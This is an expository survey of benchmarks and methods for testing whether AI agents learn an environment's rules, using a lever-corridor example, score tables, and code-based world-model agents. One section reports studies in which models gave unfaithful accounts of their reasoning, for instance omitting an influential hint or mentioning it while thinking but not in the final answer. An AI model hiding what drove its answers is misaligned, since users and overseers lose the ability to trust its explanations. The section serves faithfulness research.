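Suppose two agents roam the lever corridor with no reward for reaching the exit. The evaluator then shows them a recording of someone pulling on a red ornament in cell 3, with the door hidden, and asks whether the door is now open. An agent that has learned what the lever does answers no, while an agent that expects any red object to open the door answers yes. Both would give the same answer about a red lever in cell 1, so the evaluator has to choose questions as carefully as the changes in a transfer test. An agent that guesses gets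 half of such questions right, so a correct answer is at most twice as likely from an agent that knows the rule as from one that guesses. Five correct answers to independent questions would be up to 32 times as likely.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol called WorldTest, which has six steps:

1. The evaluator tells the agent what type of question to expect and how scoring works, but not the question itself.
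2. The agent explores the base environment without rewards. It can reset the environment as often as it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The evaluator draws the details of the question and derives a challenge environment from the base one, for example by adding a goal or changing a rule.
4. The agent forms a policy for the challenge from what it has learned.
5. The agent acts in the challenge environment.
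6. The evaluator scores the result.

The agent can explore to prepare for the type of question, but it cannot practise the answer. The score depends only on behaviour, so the evaluator can compare people with programs that store knowledge in very different ways.

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including board games such as Nim and simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129:

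- In masked-frame prediction, the agent steps through a recording with part of the grid hidden and chooses which of six pictures completes the last frame.
- In change detection, the agent plays a version in which one rule changes partway through. It has to name the first frame that the old rules could not have produced.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and it can no longer reset.

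### How people and models scored

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. The last row of the table shows what an agent could score without learning anything.

| Agent | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
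| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| Random play or guessing | at least 16% | 16.7% | 39.9% |

The 16% for change detection follows from the scoring formula. A late report earns partial credit, which shrinks towards about 0.2 as the delay grows. Random play triggers the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases on average. An agent that played at random for that long and then named the last frame would therefore average at least 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, without noticing any change. None of the models did much better than that.

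In planning, the five older models scored below random play, although the random agent had up to 1,000 steps and the models may have used far fewer. Random play always reached the goal in nine of the worlds and never did in 13, so we can learn almost nothing from a model's success in those nine but a good deal from success in the 13. Only Opus 4.6 was clearly above chance in both planning and masked-frame prediction. It scored 44.2% on masked frames, as would an agent that knew the answers to a third of the problems and guessed the rest.

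People scored 90.2% overall, compared with 39.9% for Opus 4.6, but the human figure does not describe a typical participant. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score to represent an engaged person, since many online participants make little effort. On problems scored 0 or 1, the human score is therefore 1 if about five of the 20 people succeed. If everyone had a 30% chance of solving such a problem, the human score would be 1 about 76% of the time. Each model had a single attempt at each problem.

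The gap is probably still real, though the two percentages exaggerate its size. In 12 of the worlds, all six models scored zero on all three tasks, while the human score of 90% implies that a fair number of people succeeded in almost every world.

Opus 4.6 is also older than the models that completed ARC-AGI-3. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tested ten systems, including several newer ones, in a similar way. In one of its two worlds, each system received a manual for an invented programming language whose real rules differed from those described. For example, the language silently altered whole numbers, so a command to print 100 printed 127. The systems ran their own test programs for four rounds, then had to solve 70 new tasks without running any code.

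Claude Opus 5 scored 3.8% before exploring and 89.0% afterwards. Systems given the same number of turns but no feedback from the environment scored between 0.5% and 11.0%, so the improvement came from what they learned by experimenting. However, scores varied widely between runs, with Kimi K3 reaching 79.0% in its best run and 5.7% in its worst. AutumnBench's single attempt per problem is therefore a rough measure of any one model.

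### Resets as experiments

AutumnBench also records how each agent explored. About an eighth of people's actions were resets and another eighth were waiting, while the two together made up less than 7% of every 2025 model's actions. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

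Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to learn which part of it mattered. In the lever corridor, a player who has opened the door could reset, walk left again and pull the lever one cell too early. If the door stays shut, the player knows the position matters. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people used resets for this purpose, but did not test whether resetting caused the higher scores.

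The models triggered many of the rules during exploration. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the conditional rules in the worlds' programs, compared with 92.5% for people, yet it earned only about a quarter of the marks. Most of the models scored higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were modest, at 0.3 to 0.4.

In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet saw a blue cell move after each key press and concluded that the keys steered it in odd directions. It tried a "step" command to see whether anything would move by itself, and nothing did, but its exploration notes don't mention testing the separate command for waiting a turn. The test recording then showed the cell moving when no key was pressed. Claude noted the contradiction and then invented new patterns for the movement. Warrier and colleagues found that the models often noticed evidence against a rule they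 had learned and still used the rule in their predictions.

Newer models have some of the same trouble. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a series of decisions that depended on a hidden rule, such as how strongly to intervene in a medical case. The models could test invented cases at any time. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another without telling the models. Just before the change and again at the end, they asked the models which factors mattered, and scored the answers on a scale that penalises both omissions and false claims.

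| Model | Decisions | Naming the factors | Naming what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 78% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 57% | 10% |

DeepSeek named the factors as well as Gemini did, but it was worse at naming what had changed. It also scored lower on decisions, where random choices score 0 and the best choices score 100%. Yet DeepSeek repeated more of its earlier tests after the change, an average of 16 compared with 10 for Gemini. The number of experiments an agent runs is therefore a poor substitute for asking what it learned from them.

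### A quiz that can reward seeing less

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, in which the queries are written in words. It uses 30 text-based worlds of connected rooms, with locked doors, containers and useless keys. A program first chooses tasks that together lead the agent through every reachable room and object. It repeatedly adds the task that covers the most of what is left, giving more weight to objects and interactions than to rooms. There are 224 tasks in all.

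After the tasks, the agent answers questions that the program generated from the known facts of the world. The 1,967 questions cover where things are, which rooms connect, what direction a room is in, which key fits a lock, and whether something is open or locked. Many of these facts are not rules in the sense used here, since an agent can know that the apple is in the kitchen without knowing what any action does. The questions about keys and locks come closer to testing knowledge of the rules.

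An agent cannot know what is in a room it never entered, so each question has a prerequisite, such as having visited the kitchen. If the agent has not met the prerequisite, the correct answer becomes "non-answerable". The agent is instructed to give this answer when it lacks the evidence.

The two models with the highest and lowest task success changed places on the quiz:

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B |
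|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68.75% | 34.38% |
| All questions | 50.23% | 58.55% |
| Locations | 62.52% | 63.38% |
| Connections between rooms | 51.66% | 69.87% |
| Directions | 45.68% | 58.90% |
| Keys and locks | 43.53% | 44.30% |
| States of objects | 35.93% | 43.65% |

Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to understanding. But the reversal might also come from the scoring. The quiz score is

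score = p·a + (1 − p)·u

where p is the share of questions for which the agent has met the prerequisite, a is its accuracy on those questions, and u is how often it correctly answers "non-answerable" on the rest. Exploring more raises p. If a and u stay the same and u is larger than a, this lowers the score.

Suppose one agent has seen the evidence for 80 of 100 questions and answers 55% of them correctly. It also recognises 60% of the other 20 as unanswerable, so it scores 44 + 12 = 56. A second agent has seen the evidence for only 40 questions. It answers 45% of those correctly and recognises 80% of the other 60 as unanswerable, so it scores 18 + 48 = 66, although it knows fewer than half as many facts. An agent that never left the first room could get close to 100 by answering "non-answerable" to almost everything.

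This seems to have affected the real results. Qwen's lead is largest on questions about connections (18 points) and directions (13 points), and Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that models often got these two kinds of question right by answering "non-answerable". The lead is less than a point on locations and on keys and locks. With a memory system called A-MEM, Qwen completed only 18.30% of the tasks, but its quiz score rose to 60.29%, the highest of any combination in the study.

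The reversal is therefore weak evidence that Qwen knew its worlds better than GPT-5.1 did. Evaluators could correct for this by also reporting p·a, the share of all questions that the agent answered from evidence it had seen. In the invented example, that share is 44% for the first agent and 18% for the second.

The study also found that as the worlds became larger, the model GLM-4.6 completed fewer tasks, but its quiz score stayed fairly stable. The same problem may explain this, because an agent that sees a smaller part of a larger world faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable".

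### Scoring one mechanic at a time

A total score does not show which rules an agent has learned. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) introduced MechEval, which scores world models on individual mechanics in ARC-AGI-3 games. In every query, the world model must predict the next frame from the latest frames and actions.

Accuracy over the whole frame would be misleading, because most of the screen stays the same between steps. Onoda and colleagues found that copying the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right. Suppose each frame of the lever corridor shows seven cells and a door, and a predictor models everything except the lever's effect. Over the ten actions of the shortest win, it predicts 79 of the 80 items correctly (98.75%), but a planner that relied on it would never find a way out.

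MechEval covers 69 mechanics in 20 games. Onoda and colleagues modified the games' programs to record which mechanics operate at each step and which cells they change. They then fed the world model 279 recordings of human play, one step at a time, and scored each prediction before the model learned from that step:

accuracy = changed cells predicted correctly / cells the mechanic changed

Each earlier occurrence of a mechanic counts as one exposure. The model reaches the criterion for a mechanic once its accuracy stays at or above 80% for the rest of the recordings.

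Their own model, WARC, had trained on other games and kept learning during the new one. It reached the criterion for four in five mechanics, half of them within about 80 exposures. A frozen copy, which did not learn from the new game, reached it for only one in seven. A lookup method that searched earlier steps for the same action and the same small patch of the screen reached the criterion for 16 of the 69 mechanics. Memorised transitions can therefore account for success on some of the mechanics but not most.

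WARC could also predict the effects of moves in situations it had not seen. After 10 to 19 exposures, it was about 80% accurate for unfamiliar key presses and 70% for unfamiliar clicks on the first level. For clicks on the second level, which it had not yet reached, accuracy was only about 40%.

WARC was worse at learning the conditions under which a mechanic does not apply. Once it had learned how an object moves, it predicted that the object would pass through the first wall in its way. At these first blocked moves, it correctly left only 58% of the relevant cells unchanged, compared with 89% for the frozen copy. In the corridor, the equivalent mistake would be to predict that an agent in cell 6 can walk through the closed door. A rule has a condition as well as an effect, but MechEval's main score covers only steps on which the mechanic operates, so Onoda and colleagues measured false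 changes separately.

MechEval also leaves out some essential rules. It includes a mechanic only if it operates at least three times in a typical recording, because if a mechanic occurs only once, there is no later occurrence to predict. This excludes actions such as picking up the only key on a level. It would also exclude the lever, which a player needs to pull only once.

### Questions that teach, and answers that hide knowledge

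A question can reveal part of its answer. Someone who hears "Which key opens the chest?" learns that the chest has a lock. Similarly, the recordings in masked-frame prediction show the agent the rules in action before it has to choose an answer. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, first saw the blue cell move by itself in such a recording.

Evaluators can at least stop the questions from influencing later exploration. Wang and colleagues removed their questions from the models' later context. *ExplorationBench* asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, then discarded the copy. It also tested every system before exploration, which shows how much the system could work out from the manual, the worked examples and the questions alone. In the programming world, no run scored above 15.7% at that stage.

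An agent may know the rules but answer wrongly because it cannot use them in the form the test requires. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had the actual program of every AutumnBench world, and it still scored below the human aggregate on all three types of task. In planning, it searched at most ten steps ahead. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a similar failure by Claude Opus 5 in a game about assigning guests to rooms. Opus had correctly noted two restrictions on who could go where, but it filled the rooms without planning ahead and had no safe room left for the last guest.

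To check for this, the evaluator can use an open-book control, which means telling the agent the rules and repeating the test. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) did this with 70 text games whose rules and goals players have to discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games without help and 69 when given a short description of the rules and the winning condition. Because it lost only one game with the description, most of its 52 losses without help were probably failures to discover the rules or the winning condition.

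The same control gave a different result in the programming world of *ExplorationBench*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69.5% of the tasks when it received the complete rules before exploring, 88.1% after exploring without the rules, and 91.9% when it received them after exploring. Practice seems to have helped it use the rules as well as find them. An evaluator who saw only the 69.5% might have concluded that the model was missing some of the rules, even though it had been given all of them.

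## Asking the agent to state the rule

In an explanation check, the evaluator asks an agent that uses language to say in its own words how it thinks the environment works, then tests the answer against the environment and the agent's behaviour. The testing is necessary because a run of successes can leave people and language models confident in a wrong rule.

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted, and they could announce a rule whenever they felt ready. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people got it right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026).

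A person who suspected the rule was "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fitted. But that triple also fits the real rule, so the answer is no evidence for one rule over the other. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule and fits the real one. People who were right the first time proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

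Testing cases that fit a guess can reveal that the guess is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. Klayman and Ha showed this in 1987, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) draws on their work. In the lever corridor, an agent that believes only red levers open doors will never find its mistake by pulling red levers, but one that believes pulling works from any cell will find its mistake the first time it pulls in cell 4.

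Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether eleven language models could discover number rules like Wason's. In each of up to 45 rounds, a model stated its current guess and then proposed a triple. With ordinary instructions, the models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. This measure was generous because a model got credit for stating the right rule in any round, even if it later abandoned it. For the six models that reasoned at length before answering, instructions borrowed from psychology, such as to try a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, raised the average from 42% to 56%.

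Bertolazzi and colleagues used words instead of numbers. A model might be given the names of three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule was "animals". The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of games, and it predicted that its guess would be confirmed in only 27% of its tests. The models without extended reasoning succeeded in 33% to 41% of games, and they predicted confirmation in 66% to 82% of their tests.

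Looking for counterexamples only partly explains success, though. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it tried far fewer triples that violated its guess at the rule.

### Truth, fit and cause

An evaluator can ask three separate questions about a stated rule:

- Truth: does the environment follow the rule?
- Fit: does the agent act as the rule would lead it to act?
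- Cause: does the agent act that way because of the rule?

Suppose the agents in the lever corridor can talk. The table shows how their statements would do.

| Agent | Statement | Truth | Fit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | "Pulling the lever opens the door" | yes | yes | yes |
| Cue follower | "Pulling a red object opens the door" | no | yes | yes |
| Cue follower | "Pulling the lever opens the door" | yes | only while the lever is red | no |
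| Rule learner that plans five moves ahead | "Pulling the lever opens the door" | yes | no | no |

A language model that had read about levers and doors could state the correct rule even if it had only learned to follow a color cue. Its actions in training would match the rule it stated. The evaluator would see the mismatch only after painting the lever blue and the ornament red, so comparing the agent's actions with its stated rule is useful where that rule and the alternatives lead to different actions.

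To test whether the agent's rule causes its behavior, the evaluator has to change that rule and leave the corridor alone. If the agent keeps notes, the evaluator could edit them to say that the ornament opens the door. An agent that relies on its notes should then pull at the ornament. If it still goes to the lever, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may never use its notes or may remember from experience that the edited note is wrong.

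### Rules that work for an unintended reason

A rule can fit everything the agent has seen without being the one the designer intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

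Beger and colleagues asked three models for both the rule and the finished grid. They presented the puzzles as text, with a number standing for each colour, and separately as images. They sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captured the designers' idea, an "unintended" rule worked on the examples but missed that idea, and an "incorrect" rule failed on the examples. They compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study that used images.

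| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Intended rule, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
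| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | not known |

The three middle columns cover only the puzzles with correct grids. With text, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people, but Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those grids had come from shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

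In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was instead to find the least common colours, sort them by number and return the one with the second-smallest number. This unintended rule worked on the examples and gave the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary labels, so it was the same kind of success as pulling at whatever is red.

With text, o3 produced the correct grid 21 percentage points more often than Claude did, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often (last column). With images, every model stated the intended rule more often than it produced the correct grid, partly because the models misread details such as grid size. The grid score therefore overstated the quality of o3's rules with text and understated it with images.

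Beger and colleagues judged that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. This is weaker evidence about whether the model used the rule to produce the grid, because it could have written both from reasoning that it did not report.

A single stated rule is also a poor guide to what a model usually relies on. When the models attempted 48 of the puzzles three times each, all three stated rules fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases. Some of this variation may come from how annotators categorized the rules, since pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them in a separate check.

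### Knowing a rule and failing to use it

Opus's run on the ARC-AGI-3 game ar25 showed that an agent can find the right rule and still lose. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) measured how often this happens when the agent learns the rule from a demonstration. The benchmark has 160 tasks on computers and simulated robots, with deliberately arbitrary rules, such as loading four coloured blocks into a box in a particular order. Before acting, the agent answers a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation.

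The team compared answers with actions for three models on 54 of the tasks, using video demonstrations.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra, computer tasks | GPT-6 Astra, robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the rule | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Completed the task | 57.7% | 19.6% |

Across both kinds of task, the three models identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases. They answered the question wrongly but still succeeded in at most 6% of cases. The 6% figure is less informative than it looks, at least for GPT-6 Astra, which answered wrongly less than 3% of the time and so had few chances to succeed after a wrong answer. Choosing a rule from a list is also easier than stating it unaided.

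In one robot run, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the order of the blocks and started with the right one, but could not get it to settle into the box. It tried several times to grasp the block again, then gave up and reported that it could not correct the position. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs instead of declaring the task finished. This suggests that it could often detect that its result didn't satisfy the rule.

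*ICLWorld* also tests whether the rule causes the agent's behaviour. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules, so an agent that follows a fixed habit can succeed in at most one. GPT-6 Astra completed 49%, 49% and 76% of the computer tasks under the three rules separately, but only 38% under all three. Its behaviour changed with the rule on that 38%, which is good evidence that the rule was guiding it. A single success on any other task might have come from a habit that happened to fit the rule.

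A few agents succeeded without seeing any rule. One model, which had to open a safe cell in the puzzle game Minesweeper, chose the first one in reading order, which the hidden rule also required on all three boards. Such luck was rare. Without seeing a rule, the models completed at most 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks.

The results on DiG-bench's text games were almost the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro won nearly all of them once it had the rules. Battleday and colleagues left strategies and move sequences out of the rule descriptions, so Gemini still had to work out what to do. With the rules, it also nearly stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for experiments. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels with the rules and two without them.

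The difference probably comes from how hard the actions are to carry out, which was also the main obstacle in EmbodiedLab. A move in DiG-bench is a single character, while a robot has to judge distances from camera images and keep hold of what it picks up.

### Finding rules and receiving them

An agent that works out the rules itself might also do better than one that is given them. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent, built around a small language model, that writes a rulebook and a strategy guide and revises them every five games. It starts with only a list of the actions it can take. Its success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper on a 25-cell grid with three mines. The same model, given the true rules, won 26% of games.

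This comparison does not show that discovering rules is better than receiving them. The agent that wrote its own rulebook also had reinforcement learning training and its strategy guide, while the model that received the rules had neither. A fairer comparison would give the true rules to a model with the same training and the same chance to develop a strategy.

The researchers trained an agent on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, then had it play Minesweeper without further training. The agent could still revise its rulebook and strategy guide, and it won 47% of its Minesweeper games. Much of its advantage over the untrained model therefore did not depend on training in Minesweeper.

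When an agent trained on Minesweeper without the rulebook, its success rate stayed low. An agent that wrote the rules once and never revised them improved at first, then got worse. Changing the rulebook changed how well the agent learned to play, which is evidence of a causal effect.

However, the agent could win with an incorrect rulebook. An example rulebook from Frozen Lake describes a hole both as a wall that leaves the player in place and as a space that immediately loses the game. The agent won 97% of its Frozen Lake games. Either belief is a reason to avoid holes, so ordinary play would rarely reveal which one the agent was using.

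### Explaining the environment to another agent

Sorting rules by hand takes time and judgement. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how useful an explanation is to another agent. A "scientist" agent runs ten experiments in a simulated environment and writes a short explanation of its findings. A "novice" agent, which has not seen the experiments, then uses the explanation to predict new results.

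The ten environments include the growth of sea mammals called dugongs, the spread of a disease and people's moral judgements. Gandhi and colleagues put the prediction errors on a common scale:

standardised error = (ε − ε₀) / σ₀

Here ε is the agent's error, ε₀ is the error from always predicting the average outcome, and σ₀ measures the spread of possible outcomes. A negative score means the agent did better than predicting the average.

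The novices made larger errors than the scientists who had run the experiments, so the explanations left out some of what the scientists had learned. The explanations helped with dugong growth but much less with moral judgements.

The test of communication mainly checks whether the scientist's explanation is true. A scientist that explains the environment well but acts badly can still pass, because the novice makes the predictions. But the result also depends on the novice, which may misunderstand a good explanation or already know the subject. The evaluator should therefore also test a novice without an explanation. The score can be unstable, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) found using the same benchmark.

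In the lever corridor, the novice should predict what happens as well as try to win. A scientist could write "go left three times, pull, then go right six times", and the novice would win without learning what the lever does or having any basis for predicting the result of pulling in cell 3. The questions should also include a blue lever, since "pull the red object" would lead to correct predictions in every training corridor.

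### Explanations that leave out the cause

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a clear case of an unfaithful explanation when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct and gives the same answer, but it isn't the one the model used.

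Most evaluators cannot trace a calculation in this way, but they can add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. They then find the cases in which the model switches to B and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out. The models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint only 25% of the time.

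Newer measurements show that it matters where the evaluator looks. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the text that models produce while thinking with the answers they then give to the user. Three models showed an especially large difference:

| Model | Hint acknowledged while thinking | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

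An evaluator who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. The overall rate is less certain, because two ways of judging the same study's texts gave 69.7% and 82.6%.

Even the thinking text may add little to what is already in the network. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small models that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether the network would use a hint. Before the network had written any reasoning, the probes' predictions were as accurate as those of a language model given the whole text.

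Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still be faithful, because the model might have given the same answer without it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness need to allow for models giving different answers to the same question. Suppose a model chooses B in 30% of runs without a hint and 80% with one. If the hint never stops the model from choosing B, then 30 of every 80 choices of B made with the hint would have happened anyway. The evaluator needs repeated runs with and without the hint to estimate this share.

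The evaluator can also ask the model which change to the question would alter its decision, then make that change and check whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better on this test. However, one prompting method made the suggested changes smaller and closer to the reasons people gave, but less likely to alter the model's decision. How convincing an explanation seems is therefore a poor measure of its faithfulness. A cue follower in the corridor that replied "paint the lever blue" would pass this test and also reveal what it had failed to learn.

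### The value of a stated rule

An unfaithful or incomplete explanation can still help predict how a model will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict what a model would do in a new case, with and without its explanation of an earlier decision. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected only about a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

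A correct statement is stronger evidence if the rule is hard to guess. Suppose 90% of agents that know the lever opens the door say so. If 60% of the other agents also say so, because levers usually open things, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Now suppose the door opens only after exactly three pulls. If 90% of agents that know this rule state it and 1% of the others guess it, the ratio is 90. This is why arbitrary rules like those in *ICLWorld* are useful.

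A wrong statement is evidence that an agent hasn't learned the rule, but weaker evidence if the agent has trouble putting what it knows into words. If an agent misstates the rule but passes a well-designed transfer test, an evaluator should be slow to conclude that the agent doesn't know it.

An evaluator can use even a wrong statement to decide what to test next. If an agent says that red objects open doors, the evaluator can change the colour of the lever instead of guessing which of many possible cues the agent follows. Getting the statement before the test prevents the agent from adjusting it to fit the result. The statement also has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. "Use the lever to get out" leaves out where the agent must stand and whether a second pull would close the door. A rule written as a runnable program has to predict some outcome in both cases.

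## Rules written as programs and checked against the environment

A few lines of code are enough to state the rules of the lever corridor. The program below takes the agent's cell, whether the door is open and an action, and returns the next cell and the state of the door:

```
def step(cell, door_open, action):
    if action == "pull" and cell == 1:
        return cell, True
    if action == "left":
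        return max(cell - 1, 1), door_open
    if action == "right" and (cell < 6 or door_open):
        return cell + 1, door_open
    return cell, door_open
```

Unlike "Use the lever to get out", the program specifies where the agent must stand (cell 1) and what a second pull does (nothing). An evaluator can read the rule, run it from a state the agent never reached, and compare the result with what happens in the real corridor. As with an agent's notes, the evaluator can also edit a rule to see whether it guides the agent's behaviour.

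Many of the agents that researchers built for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 write such programs for themselves. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, described an early version, and later systems follow much the same cycle:

1. The agent acts, and the harness records each transition, meaning the screen before the action, the action and the screen after it.
2. The agent writes a program that predicts the next screen.
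3. The harness replays every recorded transition through the program and reports the wrong predictions.
4. The agent revises the program until it reproduces the whole record.
5. A search inside the program looks for actions that lead to the goal, which costs no real actions.
6. The agent carries out the plan one step at a time and stops at the first outcome that the program did not predict. That outcome joins the record, and the agent revises the program again.

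### What each part of the cycle contributes

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model tools for each of these steps and let it decide when to use them. They then tested the system with one part removed at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay check | 62.3% |
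| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, an agent working without the replay check revised its program to identify the active piece. The revision improved predictions for the current level but broke rules that had worked on earlier levels, so the program's agreement with the full record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check, which prevents this kind of loss, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the record.

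The version without planning shows that an agent can have an accurate program and still play inefficiently. At the start of level 5 of ls20, its program passed all 252 replay checks. But the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete system took 65. On an earlier level, the version that did not stop at wrong predictions assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

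*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) made the replay check compulsory. Its harness blocks every scored action until the program reproduces the entire record. It handles the goal separately, because every action provides evidence about the rules but only a completed level shows what counts as winning. The agent proposes a goal, confirms that no screen so far has met it, and then tries to reach it. Its first proposal was correct on 156 of the 179 levels it completed.

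With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.3 on the public games, and 61.1 in an ordinary coding harness. The ordinary harness lacks all four of the program, the replay check, the planner and the stopping rule, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered most.

### Rival programs that fit the same record

A replay check tests a program only on what has already happened. If we replaced `cell == 1` in the corridor program with "standing at a red object", the new program would still reproduce every training episode, so we could not use the record to choose between them.

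*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes the game tu93, where a bar of 64 cells shows how much of a hidden move budget remains. After one move the bar drops to 63 cells. Because the display rounds, every budget from 43 to 127 moves fits what the player has seen. If the bar drops to 61 after the second move, nine budgets still fit, and each would end the game at a different time.

In the extreme case, a program could store the recorded transitions. Skoutnev and colleagues tested for this by returning to states their agent had visited, trying actions it had never taken there, and comparing the real outcomes with the final programs' predictions. The programs reproduced 99.4% of the recorded transitions but predicted only 70.1% of 20,790 new ones exactly. In the game wa30, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but predicted only 9.9% of the new ones.

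The agent had nevertheless completed wa30 in fewer actions than the human baseline. It may have known more about the game than it put into its program, so a poor program is only weak evidence that the agent failed to understand the rules.

Exact prediction is also a strict standard, since one wrong cell out of 4,096 counts as a failure. The program for cd82 got 43.3% of the new screens wrong, but 11 cells in a progress bar accounted for 90% of its errors. A planner could ignore most of these errors. In wa30, the errors were spread across the playing area.

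### The Algebraic World Model

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added two steps to the usual cycle. The system first writes each suspected mechanism as a separate Python check, which labels a transition true, false or not applicable. It cannot act again while any check labels a recorded transition false. It then merges overlapping checks into shared rules and translates the rules into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

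In the game lp85, where buttons move coloured tiles, the system merged eleven checks into one rule that each button rearranges the tiles in a fixed way. A merged rule could be too permissive, so the system also tests it on recorded transitions that it has deliberately corrupted. The merged rule must reject every corrupted transition that the old checks rejected. In lp85, it rejected all 55 of these and another 21 that the old checks had missed.

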